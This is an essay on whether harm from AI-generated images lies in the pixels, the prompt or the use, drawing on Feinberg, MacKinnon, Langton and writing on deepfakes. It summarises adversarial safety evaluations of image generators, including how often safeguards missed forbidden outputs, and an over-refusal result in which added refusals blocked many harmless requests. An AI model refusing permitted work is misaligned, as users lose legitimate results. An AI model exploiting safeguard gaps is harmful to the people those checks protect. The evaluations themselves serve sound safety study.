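# Whether the harm in an AI-generated image lies in the pixels, the prompt or the use

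## What lies between a prompt and a published picture?

An AI image generator makes a picture from a user's prompt, which is a written description, sometimes with a photograph to alter. People use these systems to make advertisements, diagrams, book covers and jokes. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) that its users generate 4 billion images a week. Some generated pictures do harm, for example by deceiving voters, putting a real person's face on a naked body, or explaining a dangerous procedure. People disagree about whether that harm lies in the pixels (what the picture shows), the prompt (what the user asked for) or the use (what somebody does with the picture afterwards).

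Suppose an illustrator asks a generator for a realistic picture of an adult's bare chest with a surgical scar. A hospital prints the picture in a leaflet for patients about to have heart surgery. An artist hangs a print in a gallery. A cartoonist puts a politician's slogan about health spending under it. A reader of the leaflet notices that the build and scar resemble those of a colleague who had the same operation, and sends the colleague the picture with a jeering message. The file is identical in all four cases, but the use context differs: who shows the picture to whom, where, with what words, for what purpose and with whose consent.

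### From request to repost

When the illustrator types a request, most commercial services run it through a prompt filter before generating a picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a recent version in which a language model compares the request with company policy, and the service refuses any request that breaks it. A request that passes goes to the image system, where another model checks the text again, together with any photograph the user has uploaded. Checking them together matters because an ordinary holiday photograph and a few ordinary words can produce a malicious edit.

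The generator then turns words into pixels. A diffusion model, the design behind OpenAI's older DALL·E series, starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by the words, until a picture remains. An autoregressive model, which OpenAI (2025) adopted for the image generator in GPT-4o, builds the picture piece by piece, predicting each one from the words and the pieces already in place. In both designs, most of the detail comes from patterns the model learned in training. The illustrator never specified the width of the scar or the set of the shoulders, so the picture can contain a likeness nobody intended, meaning a recognisable resemblance to a real person. Generators built into a chat model add still more detail. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes a system that can apply everything the chat model has learned to the picture.

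A prompt meant to elicit a forbidden picture does not always produce one. OpenAI tested Images 2.5 with such prompts, and one version of the model answered 77.0 percent of them with a picture that broke no rule. The safeguards blocked another 21.9 percent, and the remaining 1.09 percent would have given the user a forbidden picture. But only 10.4 percent of the sexual prompts led to a permissible picture, and the safeguards blocked 89.1 percent. Because the prompts were deliberately hostile, these results are a poor guide to everyday use. An automated grader judged whether the pictures were permissible under OpenAI's own policy.

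Before the user sees the generated picture, the service checks it with an image classifier, a model that gives a picture a score or a label such as "unsafe". OpenAI uses the same safety model that checks the inputs. If the picture passes, the service delivers the file with two marks of origin, metadata in an industry format called C2PA and an invisible watermark in the pixels called SynthID, which comes from Google DeepMind.

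Once the company delivers the picture, it has little control over what happens next. The user publishes the picture with a caption, a social media platform applies its own rules and filters, and other people repost it, often with new words. Some users make pictures without going through a company, by downloading a generator and running it on their own computers, where they can switch off any checks.

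### Who knows what

At no point in this chain does anyone hold all the facts that bear on harm.

| Step | Available there | Usually missing there |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The user's real purpose | How the picture will turn out |
| Prompt filter | The wording, any uploaded photograph | The finished picture, the later use |
| Generator | The same request, patterns from training | The user's real purpose, the eventual audience |
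| Image classifier | The finished picture, in some systems also the prompt | The caption, the audience, the consent of anyone the picture resembles |
| Delivery | The user now has the picture and any plans for it | What other people will do with it |
| Publication | The caption, the account, the audience, viewers' complaints | The prompt, and often whether a generator made the picture |
| Reposting | A new caption and a new audience | The original caption and the maker's purpose |

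A company that runs both a generator and a social network could join some of these records, but that would not help with the jeering message. Its sender found the picture in a leaflet and never wrote a prompt that a filter could refuse. The messaging service carries the insult but has no reason to suspect a resemblance. The targeted colleague sees it immediately, so their complaint is the best evidence anyone in the chain is likely to get.

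What viewers know also changes what they think a picture shows. In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) recruited 637 people to rate 1,000 pairs of prompts and generated pictures, all from a collection of adversarial prompts. One prompt asked for red paint over a sleeping man. Raters picked "violent" as the reason for harm 28 times and "not harmful" 4 times, and some commented that the description said paint but anyone who hadn't read it would assume blood. Every rater could see the prompt, so the study can't show how much difference the prompt makes. But the comments do show that some raters were judging on behalf of an audience that knew less than they did. The same raters consistently scored the harm to others above the harm to themselves.

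### Harm, wrong and offence

The usual vocabulary for distinguishing the kinds of trouble caused by a jeering message, a forged news photograph and an unwelcome surprise in a gallery comes from the American philosopher Joel Feinberg. In his four-volume *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*, which began in 1984 with *Harm to Others*, Feinberg asked what conduct a state may forbid. As Cohen (2018) explains in *Harm*, Feinberg distinguished between harming people by setting back their interests and harming them by wronging them, or treating them unjustly. John Stuart Mill's harm principle allows coercion only to prevent harm to others, and for that purpose Feinberg counted only wrongful setbacks to someone's interests as harms.

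A wrong, in Feinberg's sense, is a morally indefensible violation of someone's rights. It can occur without a loss, and people can also suffer losses without being wronged. A photographer who would have sold a hospital a picture loses income when the hospital uses a generated one, but the hospital was free to choose and, on most views, did the photographer no wrong. An artist who promised never to exhibit a sitter's portrait wrongs the sitter by exhibiting it, even if the sitter loses nothing.

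In his 1977 essay *Harm and Self-Interest*, Feinberg says that people have an interest in something when they stand to gain or lose by how it turns out, and that disappointment alone is not a harm. A passer-by who pities the victim of a hit-and-run driver is not harmed, but the victim's loving parent is, because the parent has a stake in the child's welfare. A stranger who winces at the jeering message is likewise not harmed. People can also be harmed without feeling anything. In *Taming the Beast*, a 1985 review of *Harm to Others*, Henberg gives Feinberg's example of a person whose reputation is damaged without their knowledge. If the sender passes the picture round the office as a real photograph of the colleague, the colleague may lose standing there and never learn why.

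Feinberg defines offence as covering various mental states that do not hurt but that everyone dislikes, including disgust, embarrassment, shame and anxiety (the definition is reproduced in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Questions on Feinberg, Offense to Others*, 2023). He thought the law could sometimes restrict serious offence even where there was no harm. His 1973 chapter *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle* makes a point that bears directly on pictures: a carefully limited rule against offence would reach some things, such as nudity in public, that are inoffensive in themselves and offend only in the wrong circumstances.

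In a 1986 review of Feinberg's second volume, the political scientist Stanley Brubaker lists the factors Feinberg uses to decide when offence is serious enough. Feinberg weighs the magnitude of the offence, how easily people could have avoided it, and whether they exposed themselves to it willingly against the conduct's importance to the person doing it, its social value, the locality, the alternatives open to that person, and any spite or malice. Apart from magnitude, nearly all of these factors belong to the use context. Visitors to the gallery chose to come and can walk away, the leaflet has an obvious social value, and the message arrives unasked from a sender who intends to hurt the recipient.

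What Feinberg called profound offence does not fit this pattern, because merely knowing that something is going on is enough to cause it. A person might object to a picture's existence even if it stays in a locked drawer. Feinberg answered that people in such cases are really complaining that the act is immoral, and that immorality which violates nobody's rights is no ground for a criminal law. Brubaker replied that this will persuade only readers who already accept Feinberg's liberalism. That seems to describe the dispute correctly, and it means that Feinberg's scheme is not enough to refute someone who thinks certain pictures are wrong wherever they are.

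The scheme is unclear in other places too. Cohen discusses two critics. John Horton argues that no uncontroversial line separates harmful from harmless acts, and Ben Bradley would drop the concept of harm altogether. Cohen answers that clear cases exist and that people can reason from them to the unclear ones. Distress is an unclear case. Free Speech Debate's *Prevent harm, allow offence?* asks how to separate the mental harm that harassment causes from mere offence, and a single jeering message could be either, depending on what came before it and how it affects the colleague's life. Simpson (2018) also raises a practical worry in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, arguing that rules against offence can make people readier to take it.

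### Three meanings of "where the harm lies"

People may blame a generated picture for three kinds of harm. Harm of depiction is harm or wrong that they attribute to what the picture shows, whatever anyone then does with it. Harm of use comes from an act someone performs with the picture, such as deceiving, harassing or extorting. Harm in the making falls on people while the picture is being produced, including through the photographs a model learned from. If a developer trained the generator on patients' clinical photographs without their consent, those patients may have a complaint against even a helpful leaflet. The jeering message is a harm of use. It is doubtful that the scar picture could involve any harm of depiction. On Feinberg's account, anyone who says it does must either name a person whose interests the picture sets back or claim a wrong without a harm.

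The question "where does the harm lie?" can mean what makes a picture harmful, what caused the harm, or where someone could best stop it. The picture in the message is harmful because of the combination of the likeness, the insult and the act of sending it to that person. The sender's decision is the cause that matters for blame, although the message would not have existed without the illustrator, the generator and the hospital. The messaging service may be the best place to stop further messages because it can suspend the sender's account, though nobody would accuse it of harassment.

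Dangerous instructions show the same separation more clearly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes the company's attempts to make its model produce pictures, such as infographics, that would help a novice make biological toxins. A bioweapons expert judged a few of them accurate enough that they might help. The harm would be a poisoning, which is a harm of use caused by the poisoner. OpenAI still blocks the picture because that is the last point at which it can act, so a company can sensibly filter pixels without believing that the harm is in them.

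A company can measure how well each stopping point works. In a separate evaluation for the same system card, OpenAI generated 3,112 pictures from hostile prompts that covered all its safety categories, such as violence and sexual content. An automated grader judged that 685 of the pictures broke the company's policy, and OpenAI checked which of its safeguards would have caught them. The check on the prompt caught 529, or 77.2 percent, and the check on images caught 598, or 87.3 percent. Together they caught 658, including 60 that only the prompt check caught. In the model's "thinking" mode, which reasons before it draws, the prompt check caught only 47.8 percent of the forbidden pictures and the image check 76.9 percent. The grader decided what counted as a violation by judging the finished pictures, and the percentages measure only how often each check matched its decisions, so they don't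 show that harm lies more in pictures than in prompts.

The best place to stop a harm also depends on the drawbacks of stopping it there. Chandra (2024), in *Analyzing Harms from AI-Generated Images and Safeguarding Online Authenticity*, favours attaching information about origin to the image, which leaves the picture in circulation. Refusing the request is harsher. When OpenAI tested the GPT-4o generator on conversations from people hired to attack it, adding the chat model's own refusals to the automatic blocks raised the share of cases with no forbidden output from 95.5 to 97.1 percent. But the system also refused more harmless requests, and the share of permissible requests it allowed fell from 94.1 to 85.6 percent. It could easily make that mistake with a request for a bare chest with a scar. The hospital would then lose its leaflet picture, while anyone who wanted to mock the colleague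 could still find another.

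## Can what a picture shows be harmful in itself?

The same scar picture helped patients in a leaflet and humiliated a colleague in a message, which suggests that the harm was not in the pixels. Philosophers test such claims by asking whether harm supervenes on a feature, meaning that no two cases alike in that feature can differ in harm. One pair of cases that share the feature, only one of which does harm, is enough to show that it does not.

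The leaflet and the message are such a pair for the pixels. They are also a counterexample for the prompt, because both come from a single request by the illustrator. The illustrator could also run the same prompt twice and get two different chests, only one of which resembles the colleague's.

Two images can be used in the same way and differ in the harm they cause. Suppose two hospitals, with the same good intentions, give similar patients a leaflet containing an AI-generated diagram of how to dress a wound. The captions are identical and one diagram is correct, but the other shows the dressing a few centimetres too low, nobody on the staff notices, and some patients get infections. Since only the pictures differ, a sensible version of the view that harm lies in the use has to say that harm depends on the picture together with what people do with it.

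A weaker version of the pixel view passes the test. Even if harm in general is not fixed by the pixels alone, some pictures might do harm, or wrong somebody, in every possible use. Anyone who believes this needs an example of a picture that would still do so whatever its caption, audience, purpose or history.

### Two pairs of identical pictures

On 5 December 2012, the front page of the New York Post carried a photograph of a man on the tracks at a station, moments before a train killed him. In *Photographic Deception*, Zsolt Bátori (2015) suggests that someone who saw it without explanation might assume it was a poor-quality film still. The Post's readers knew it was a photograph, and many were outraged. Bátori argues that even a photorealistic drawing with the same visual properties could not have had the same effect. His explanation, which draws on the philosopher Kendall Walton, is that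 the photograph would have looked different if the scene had looked different, whereas a drawing matches its scene only if the artist chooses to make it match.

Now replace the drawing with a generated file that is identical to the photograph, pixel for pixel. Its appearance depends on a prompt, some noise and the training pictures, and not on anything that happened at a station. An editor who prints it as news deceives readers about a death that never occurred. An editor who prints the photograph tells the truth, but may wrong the dying man and his family by using his last moments to sell newspapers. The two pictures can do different harms, and nobody could work out which from the pixels alone. (An invisible watermark would make the files differ slightly, but not every generator adds one.)

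The other pair concerns likeness. Suppose someone sends the scar picture to two offices. It looks like nobody in one office, where people delete it, but like the colleague in the other. Robert Hopkins's *Explaining Depiction* distinguishes a portrait, which depicts a particular person, from the many genre paintings that depict someone of a certain type but no one in particular. A viewer can read the type from the surface, such as a heavily built adult with a scar down the breastbone, but whether a real person fits that description depends on the world outside the picture.

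Likeness is therefore a relation, like being taller than someone, and it can change when either side changes. A generated face that resembles nobody today may resemble a particular adult in twenty years, even though the file has stayed the same. Likeness also differs from depiction. A portrait of one identical twin resembles the other just as closely but does not depict them. The illustrator had nobody in mind and no camera recorded anyone, so it is doubtful that the scar picture depicts the colleague. The message still hurts because its sender exploits the resemblance and people in the office recognise it.

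People who object to a sexual deepfake usually object to its content, which they describe as "a naked picture of her". The word "her" refers to a person, and inspecting the pixels cannot establish that she exists or that she did not consent. This weakens the view that the harm lies in the pixels, even before we consider how the image is used.

### Pornography as an act

The best-known argument that some pictures are harmful in themselves comes from the American legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon. She and the writer Andrea Dworkin drafted local laws that treated pornography as a violation of women's civil rights. One version defined it as "the graphic sexually explicit subordination of women in pictures or words". According to MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on Langton's "Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts", this definition is a stipulation, so the argument covers only material that fits it and leaves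 out much of what people ordinarily call pornography. The notes also stress that, on this definition, pornography is itself an act of subordination, not merely a cause of it.

In *Pornography as Defamation and Discrimination*, MacKinnon (1991) locates the deepest injury in what pornography does rather than in what it shows. She describes its content at length and then observes that those paragraphs "say what it says but do not do what it does". Some of the harm occurs when pornography is made, and at hearings in Minneapolis women testified that men had coerced them into performing. Viewers can also cause harm afterwards. Other witnesses described rapes modelled on particular magazines, and MacKinnon cites laboratory experiments in which violent pornography made men more aggressive towards women.

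Along the same lines, the proposed law would have allowed lawsuits over coercing someone into pornography, forcing it on a person, assault caused by a specific work, and trafficking. Only the trafficking provision targets the material regardless of what a particular buyer does with it. When the woman in a generated picture does not exist, nobody coerced her into posing, so the case against the picture rests much more on its effects on viewers. The experiments are evidence of such effects, but a raised average does not show that every viewing does harm. The modest pixel view is true only if every viewing harms or wrongs somebody.

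In *Speech Acts and Unspeakable Acts* (1993), the philosopher Rae Langton tried to explain how pornography could itself be harmful, using J. L. Austin's distinction between three things a speaker does. Someone who shouts "Fire!" in a bakery utters a word with a meaning (the locution), warns the customers in uttering it (the illocution), and gets them to leave by uttering it (the perlocution). Some illocutions subordinate people. When a legislator in apartheid South Africa enacted the words "Blacks are not permitted to vote", the enactment itself took away the right, before anyone was kept from voting. It ranked Black people as inferior, legitimated discrimination against them and deprived them of powers. Langton argued that pornography can likewise rank women as sexual objects and legitimate violence against them, provided its makers have authority about sex in the eyes of its audience, whereas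 a news report that shows the same abuse does neither.

Langton claims only that the argument is coherent and plausible, not that it is ultimately sound, as Lorna Finlayson notes in *How to Screw Things with Words* (2014). The argument makes the harm depend on the speech act as well as the content. Langton's *Free speech, media speech, and objectifying speech* (2014) repeats an example from John Stuart Mill, who thought that the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor should circulate freely in the press, but that the law could punish someone for delivering the same opinion to an excited mob.

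Jennifer Saul (2006), in *Pornography, speech acts and context*, used this dependence on context to argue against Langton. Saul imagines Ethel, who lives where people communicate without speaking and makes a sign reading "I do". Ethel uses it once to marry and once to confess to a murder. The sign has no force as a speech act until Ethel holds it up. If a pornographic film works like the sign, the most Langton can say is that viewings of pornography are sometimes the subordination of women.

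Claudia Bianchi (2008), in *Indexical speech acts and pornography*, replied that Saul had picked the wrong context. Suppose Mr Jones leaves his wife a note at 8 a.m. asking her to meet him "in two hours", expecting her to find it at 5 p.m. He means 7 p.m., even if she finds the note at noon. On Bianchi's view, the maker's intended audience and occasion determine what a recording does, as long as the audience can tell what the maker intended. A film made to subordinate women would then do so even when shown to a critical audience.

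In *Contexts and pornography*, Mari Mikkola (2008) questions both the appeal to pornographers' intentions and the analogy with written notes. Pornographers may simply want money, and they don't know who will watch their films, which people view for arousal but also during feminist talks. In Mikkola's version of the note example, Mr Jones loses his voice and writes one reusable note, which he shows to his wife on Monday at 5 p.m. and to a colleague on Wednesday at 10 a.m. The note's "two hours" is counted from each showing. Louise Antony makes a more basic objection in *Be What I Say*, denying that an illocutionary act can make anyone subordinated at all.

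Mikkola's position is stronger than Bianchi's for pictures that circulate widely, but generated pictures vary in how widely they circulate. A user who makes one degrading picture to send to one woman is in the position of Mr Jones with his original note, and the purpose behind the prompt tells us a great deal about the act. A picture made for a stock library is much closer to Ethel's sign. In both cases, the act depends on more than the pixels.

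### Warning, mocking and lying

Philosophers had applied Austin's theory to pictures long before this dispute. Søren Kjørup, in *George Inness and the Battle at Hastings* (1974), and David Novitz, in *Pictures and their Use in Communication* (1977), compared presenting a picture to uttering a sentence. In the version Bátori sets out, the literal meaning of a picture is what viewers recognise in it, and the context determines what somebody does by showing it. Someone who puts a drawing of a lightning bolt on an electrical cabinet warns people of high voltage, but a sign-maker who prints the same drawing in a catalogue does not. Similarly, the hospital uses the scar picture to inform people, while the cartoonist uses it to mock.

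Context matters even more for pictures than for most sentences. Klaus Sachs-Hombach argues in *Acting with pictures* (2016) that pictures leave a good deal undetermined, so any change of context easily alters their effects. Volkmar Taube objects in *Bildliche Sprechakte* (1992) that Kjørup's theory has no account of pictorial fiction. This omission is serious for generated pictures, because many of them show invented scenes that nobody presents as true.

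On 9 August 1997 the British newspaper The Mirror printed a photograph edited so that Diana, Princess of Wales, and Dodi Fayed seemed about to kiss. In the original, Fayed was facing in a different direction. Emanuel Viebahn argues in *How pictures can lie* (2019), a post for Oxford University Press's blog, that people can lie with a photograph, because to lie is to commit oneself to something one believes to be false. Many philosophers hold instead that liars must say something they believe to be false, which would mean that no picture can be a lie.

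Viebahn uses deniability to distinguish lying from misleading. Suppose Bert has to work late but plans to go to a party afterwards, and he tells Anne "I have to work late" so that she'll think he won't be there. He misleads her, but he can later insist that he never said he wasn't going. The Mirror could not plausibly have denied claiming that the couple were facing each other. An unedited photograph can also mislead, for instance if someone uses a picture of two people face to face to suggest that they were talking. An inaccurate picture isn't necessarily a lie, because a novelist who puts an invented kiss on a book cover makes no claim about the real world.

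Bátori explains that viewers assume by default that a photograph records how a scene looked, and adjust when they have reason to. Nobody thinks a black-and-white picture shows a grey world, and few readers trust the bodies in fashion magazines. But if a company newsletter erases a sacked employee from a group photograph and conceals the edit, readers have no reason to adjust, and the picture deceives them. So the same realistic picture can deceive an audience that trusts photographs and leave a more suspicious audience unharmed.

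### Depicting and endorsing

A picture can also be objectionable without asserting anything false. Kelly Weirich's *Fears for the Fear Machine* (2024) discusses a generated illustration of a frightened white woman on a British bus, with several identical dark-skinned men grinning behind her. Weirich points out that nobody would take this for a record of a real event, so it is not misinformation in the way a faked photograph is. It still represents Britain as threatened by brown-skinned men, whom it shows as interchangeable. Much of that attitude is in the pixels, in the repeated faces and the Union Jack on the object the woman is holding.

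Philosophers of art have examined this difference between depicting something and endorsing it most closely in the case of *The Rape of Europa*, which Titian painted for Philip II of Spain around 1560. In *Where Ethics and Aesthetics Meet* (2003), A. W. Eaton argues that Titian's treatment of the subject eroticises rape, and that this ethical defect makes the painting worse as a work of art. CounterPunch's *Learning from Opera (and Old Master Painting)* (2025) contrasts Titian's erotic appeal to the spectator with a small painting of the same myth on ivory by the eighteenth-century Venetian artist Rosalba Carriera, which it interprets as showing a woman's perspective.

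Berys Gaut defends a general theory of this sort, which he calls ethicism. Works of art invite responses, such as pity, amusement or desire. If it would be wrong to have the response a work invites, viewers have reason not to respond that way, and to that extent the work fails on its own terms. This is the most promising version of the pixel view so far. Two artists can depict the same story with different attitudes, and the visible differences between their pictures help explain why the attitudes differ.

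Even so, Eaton's argument doesn't quite show that a picture can be harmful in itself. Eaton concludes that the painting has an ethical and artistic defect, but in Feinberg's terms a defect neither sets back anyone's interests nor violates their rights. Showing that the painting harms women would take further evidence about how it affects viewers. A lecturer who shows it to explain Eaton's argument displays all of its eroticism without endorsing it.

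The attitude also depends partly on the story. The canvas shows an abduction. The Gardner Museum's commentary on *The Rape of Europa* describes Europa clinging to the bull's horn and waving red silk to raise the alarm. It says that Jupiter disguised himself as the bull "in order to seduce her", and a little later that he raped her on Crete. Viewers who don't know the myth could see her fear and the sensuality of the painting, but they would not know that it eroticises a rape.

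### Is safety a property of a picture?

A similar dispute about whole AI systems began in March 2024, when the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster emails someone a malicious link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment, as many legitimate emails do. The malice is in the linked page or attachment, which the language model has no access to, so the only way to make a model refuse all phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails. They argue that the output is harmless in itself and that the system producing it lacks the information needed to predict its use.

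Both parts of the argument carry over to the scar picture, but the argument is weaker for single images than for models. A model can produce millions of different things, good and bad, so calling the model itself safe or unsafe is not very informative. A finished picture is only one thing, and sometimes its details are strong evidence of how it will be used. A realistic driving licence with a real person's name and a stranger's face has few innocent purposes. Even that evidence isn't conclusive, because a film company might have ordered the licence as a prop, with everyone's agreement.

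Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions for content that is "intrinsically problematic regardless of what someone does with it", and name AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and copyrighted work that a model has memorised. The copyright exception doesn't support the view that harm lies in the pixels, because the same infringing picture would be lawful if the owner had granted a licence. With CSAM, the clearest wrong is to the real child whose abuse a photograph records, and that wrong also depends on the picture's history. It is harder to say whether the exception holds when there was no such child.

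Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed intimate pictures made without consent as another exception, but withdrew it after a reader objected that the model can't tell whether a request is consensual. To refuse all such pictures, a model would have to refuse all intimate pictures. The same objection applies to an image classifier examining the finished image. But Narayanan and Kapoor added that refusing every nude is still a worthwhile tradeoff for many developers, whereas refusing every email is hard to justify.

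### The case for a rule about content

Given this concession, the best defence of the pixel view is to accept that the same picture can be harmful in one use and harmless in another. A rule about content can still be right if nearly every actual use of that kind of picture is harmful. Laws against drunk driving are reasonable for a similar reason, even though some drunk drivers get home without hurting anyone. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) gives Narayanan and Kapoor much the same answer, arguing that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it.

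A little arithmetic shows how strong the reply is. Let p be the share of requests for some kind of picture that would lead to a harmful use. Let H be the average harm of such a use, B the average benefit of a harmless one, and m the fraction of the harm that a refusal prevents, given that some users will get the picture elsewhere. If harmless users lose the whole benefit, refusing does more good than bad when

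p × m × H > (1 − p) × B.

Suppose, for illustration, that a harmful use does twenty times as much harm as a harmless one does good. If refusal prevents all the harm, a ban does more good than harm once more than 1 request in 21 is harmful. If three-quarters of the malicious users get the picture elsewhere, the threshold rises to 1 in 6. A ban can therefore be justified even when most uses are harmless. For a picture that could help someone make a biological toxin, the potential harm is so large that a ban might be justified even if only a tiny share of requests were harmful.

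The reply succeeds as a defence of some rules, but it treats the pixels as evidence of a probable use, so a supporter of the use view can accept the same rules. The justification also depends on how often such pictures are used harmfully, so it can lapse. Weirich suggests that someone with a phobia of grasshoppers might generate a picture of a person like themselves holding one, as part of exposure therapy. If many people used frightening pictures this way, p would fall and a ban on them would be harder to defend.

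Choosing which kind of picture to ban is harder. A filter can recognise bare chests fairly well, but many uses of those pictures are harmless. Nearly every use of sexual pictures of real people who have refused consent is harmful, but a filter can't recognise them from the pixels alone, because whether a picture shows a real person and whether that person refused depend on facts outside it. A content rule works best when the dangerous feature is visible, such as a legible recipe for a toxin. For nudity, a company has to ban a broader category than the one it is worried about. It could exempt hospitals, but it would then need to know who was requesting the picture.

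## Is anyone harmed by a picture that only its maker sees?

Most of the pictures discussed so far did harm because somebody showed them to somebody else. The jeering message needed a recipient, and The Mirror's faked near-kiss needed readers. A picture that stays on its maker's computer has no caption and no audience. If it can still harm or wrong someone, the view that harm lies in the use is hard to defend, because the picture has hardly been used. The examples philosophers argue about are sexual deepfakes, which are synthetic nude or sexual pictures of an identifiable real person, made without that person's consent.

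### The pervert's dilemma

In 2020 the philosopher Carl Öhman described a case that Kirkpatrick (2026) examines in detail in *Deepfakes at face value*. Somebody puts ordinary videos of themselves online. Another person feeds the videos to a program, which produces a pornographic video with the first person's face. The technology guarantees that nobody except the maker, not even the subject, can ever see the video or learn that it exists.

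Öhman expects most people to think that the maker has done something wrong. But most people also tolerate private sexual fantasies, and a fantasy is likewise an image that somebody assembles from what they have seen. Öhman called the puzzle the pervert's dilemma. It consists of three claims that cannot all be true:

1. Making a pornographic deepfake of someone without their consent is wrong.
2. Having a private sexual fantasy about someone without their consent is normally not wrong.
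3. If the subject can never find out and the video can never spread, there is no morally relevant difference between the two.

Öhman argues that the effort of making a video doesn't show a worse intention than daydreaming does, since an elaborate fantasy can take effort too and software has made deepfakes almost effortless.

Two legal scholars, McGlynn and Toparlak (2024), give a more practical reply in *Creating Sexually Explicit Deepfakes*, where they reject sexual fantasy as a defence for people who create them. The maker of a deepfake can share the file on purpose or by accident, and a hacker can steal it. That is a strong reason for a law against making these pictures, since no real computer offers Öhman's guarantees. The philosophers Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins remark that perfect security would take something like an isolated computer in a bunker on an island. But the danger McGlynn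 and Toparlak describe is that the picture will reach other people, which would be a harm of use. If the maker deletes the file and nobody else ever sees it, the subject was put at risk but did not suffer that harm.

### One video or a whole practice

Öhman's solution is to give up the first claim for isolated cases and accept that a single video made under the two guarantees is no worse than a fantasy. But Öhman argues that deepfake pornography as a practice is wrong because it helps to reduce women to sexual objects, even if nobody can trace that damage to any particular video. Öhman compares the practice to a heap of sand, which remains a heap when someone takes away a grain. On this view, people judge sexual fantasies more leniently because they are not a gendered practice in the same way.

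Öhman applies the same test to a man who draws realistic pornographic pictures of women he has seen that day and then destroys them. Whether this is wrong depends on the role such drawings play in society. Öhman knows of no society today in which they are a common means of oppressing women, but there could be one. So two equally explicit private pictures could differ morally because of what other people do with pictures of that kind, rather than because of anything in the pixels.

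Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, similarly places deepfakes in a longer history of people using images as weapons against women. Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, focus more on the individual victim. They call deepfake pornography "virtual domination", a form of sexual objectification that its makers direct at specific women.

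Öhman's solution leaves it unclear what a perfectly secret video adds to the practice. Its maker may pay for an app that other customers use to harass people, or may come to treat women worse. Those would be real harms, but they come from the payment and the maker's later behaviour. A maker who pays nothing and treats everyone as before would contribute to neither. Kirkpatrick raises a different objection. If the subject were a rich, white, heterosexual Western man, most people would probably think the video wronged him too, and the oppression of women can't explain why.

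### Whose face is it?

*The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* (de Ruiter, 2021) argues that whether a picture is wrong depends mainly on whether the person in it would object, but also on whether it deceives viewers and what its maker intended. De Ruiter proposes a right to digital self-representation, which forbids others to manipulate data representing someone's face or voice into highly realistic footage that the person would object to. The right doesn't let people control everything that others publish about them.

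De Ruiter's argument starts from Immanuel Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means to our own ends. A maker who ignores what the person depicted wants treats that person merely as a means. But so does someone who writes an obscene story about a neighbour without caring what the neighbour wants, so the principle does not explain what is special about deepfakes. De Ruiter therefore adds an idea from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, that people do not merely have bodies but are bodies. Other people recognise us by our faces, and we recognise ourselves by them, which makes it hard to see a realistic video of one's own face as a video of someone else.

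This account explains why consent matters so much. A husband who puts his wife's face into a famous late-night show may not wrong her if she would enjoy it, but the same file would violate her right if she hated the idea. Here too, the pixels alone don't determine whether she is wronged.

De Ruiter's account applies less clearly to Öhman's case. De Ruiter says that a pornographic deepfake would wrong its subject even if nobody but the subject saw it, but Öhman's case guarantees that the subject never sees it either. Much of De Ruiter's argument also concerns how people form an identity in their dealings with others, and a file that nobody else knows about doesn't interfere with those dealings.

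Story and Jenkins (2023) conclude that making a deepfake and watching it privately may not be wrong in itself. They argue that people have a right that others not tamper with their social identity, because everyone has an interest in shaping their own relationships. Somebody who publishes a fake video of a person deliberately alters how others see that person, but somebody who keeps it private need not intend to. Story and Jenkins grant that private deepfakes are worrying, partly because watching one could change how its maker treats the subject, but they note that a fantasy could do the same.

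### A wrong that leaves no trace

Suppose a stranger lets himself into a house while its owner is at work, sits in an armchair for an hour, and leaves everything as it was. The owner never finds out and has lost nothing, yet most people would say the stranger wronged the owner. In 2006 the philosopher Arthur Ripstein used this kind of harmless trespass to argue against Mill's harm principle, which seems unable to explain why the law may forbid it. Ripstein appeals instead to each person's independence. The house is the owner's to control, and the stranger acted as though it were his own.

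Kirkpatrick applies this reasoning to deepfakes. Besides our interest in being healthy, liked and well off, we have an interest in deciding what others may do with certain things that are ours. Kirkpatrick argues that these include our faces and voices. Anyone who uses a person's face to make a synthetic performance without permission takes over a decision that belonged to that person. In Feinberg's terms, this would be a wrong without a harm, since the secret video leaves the subject's health, reputation and relationships unchanged.

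Two of Kirkpatrick's examples separate this wrong from what a picture shows. In the first, a debtor owes £50 and intends to pay, but the creditor steals the debtor's chequebook, forges a cheque for that amount and cashes it. The creditor was entitled to the money but still wronged the debtor by forging the signature. In the second, a pornographic actor has made a film that is widely available. Somebody hires a body double to re-enact a scene and uses machine learning to add the actor's face, producing a frame-by-frame duplicate. The new video shows nothing the actor hasn't already agreed to show, but Kirkpatrick thinks it wrongs the actor.

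If that is right, the wrong cannot depend on the pixels alone, because the two videos look the same and the actor agreed to only one of them. The wrong lies in how the second video came about, so it is a harm in the making, in the broad sense of harm that includes wrongs. The most developed argument that a secret picture can wrong someone therefore does not support the view that the harm is in what the picture shows.

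Kirkpatrick has to avoid condemning too much. People take photographs of strangers to the hairdresser, paint celebrities from press pictures, draw rude cartoons of politicians, and use yearbook photographs to prompt sexual fantasies, all of which Kirkpatrick regards as permissible. In Kirkpatrick's view, a painter interprets a person through skill, whereas a deepfake program processes the person's features to simulate their presence. A fantasy produces nothing outside the mind, so it isn't an act that rules between people can govern. On these grounds, Kirkpatrick rejects the third claim in Öhman's dilemma.

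The argument relies heavily on the distinction between painting and processing, perhaps too heavily. A user who privately generates a picture of a friend in a spacesuit also uses the friend's face as raw material. Either this wrongs the friend, which is hard to believe, or friends tacitly permit such pictures. If they do, it is because the picture is innocent, so its content still matters as a guide to what people can be presumed to accept. Generators that work from words alone cause another problem, because a user could describe a neighbour precisely enough to produce a good likeness without uploading a photograph. The neighbour would probably object as strongly as if a photograph had been used, although the method is much closer to that of the painter with a good memory.

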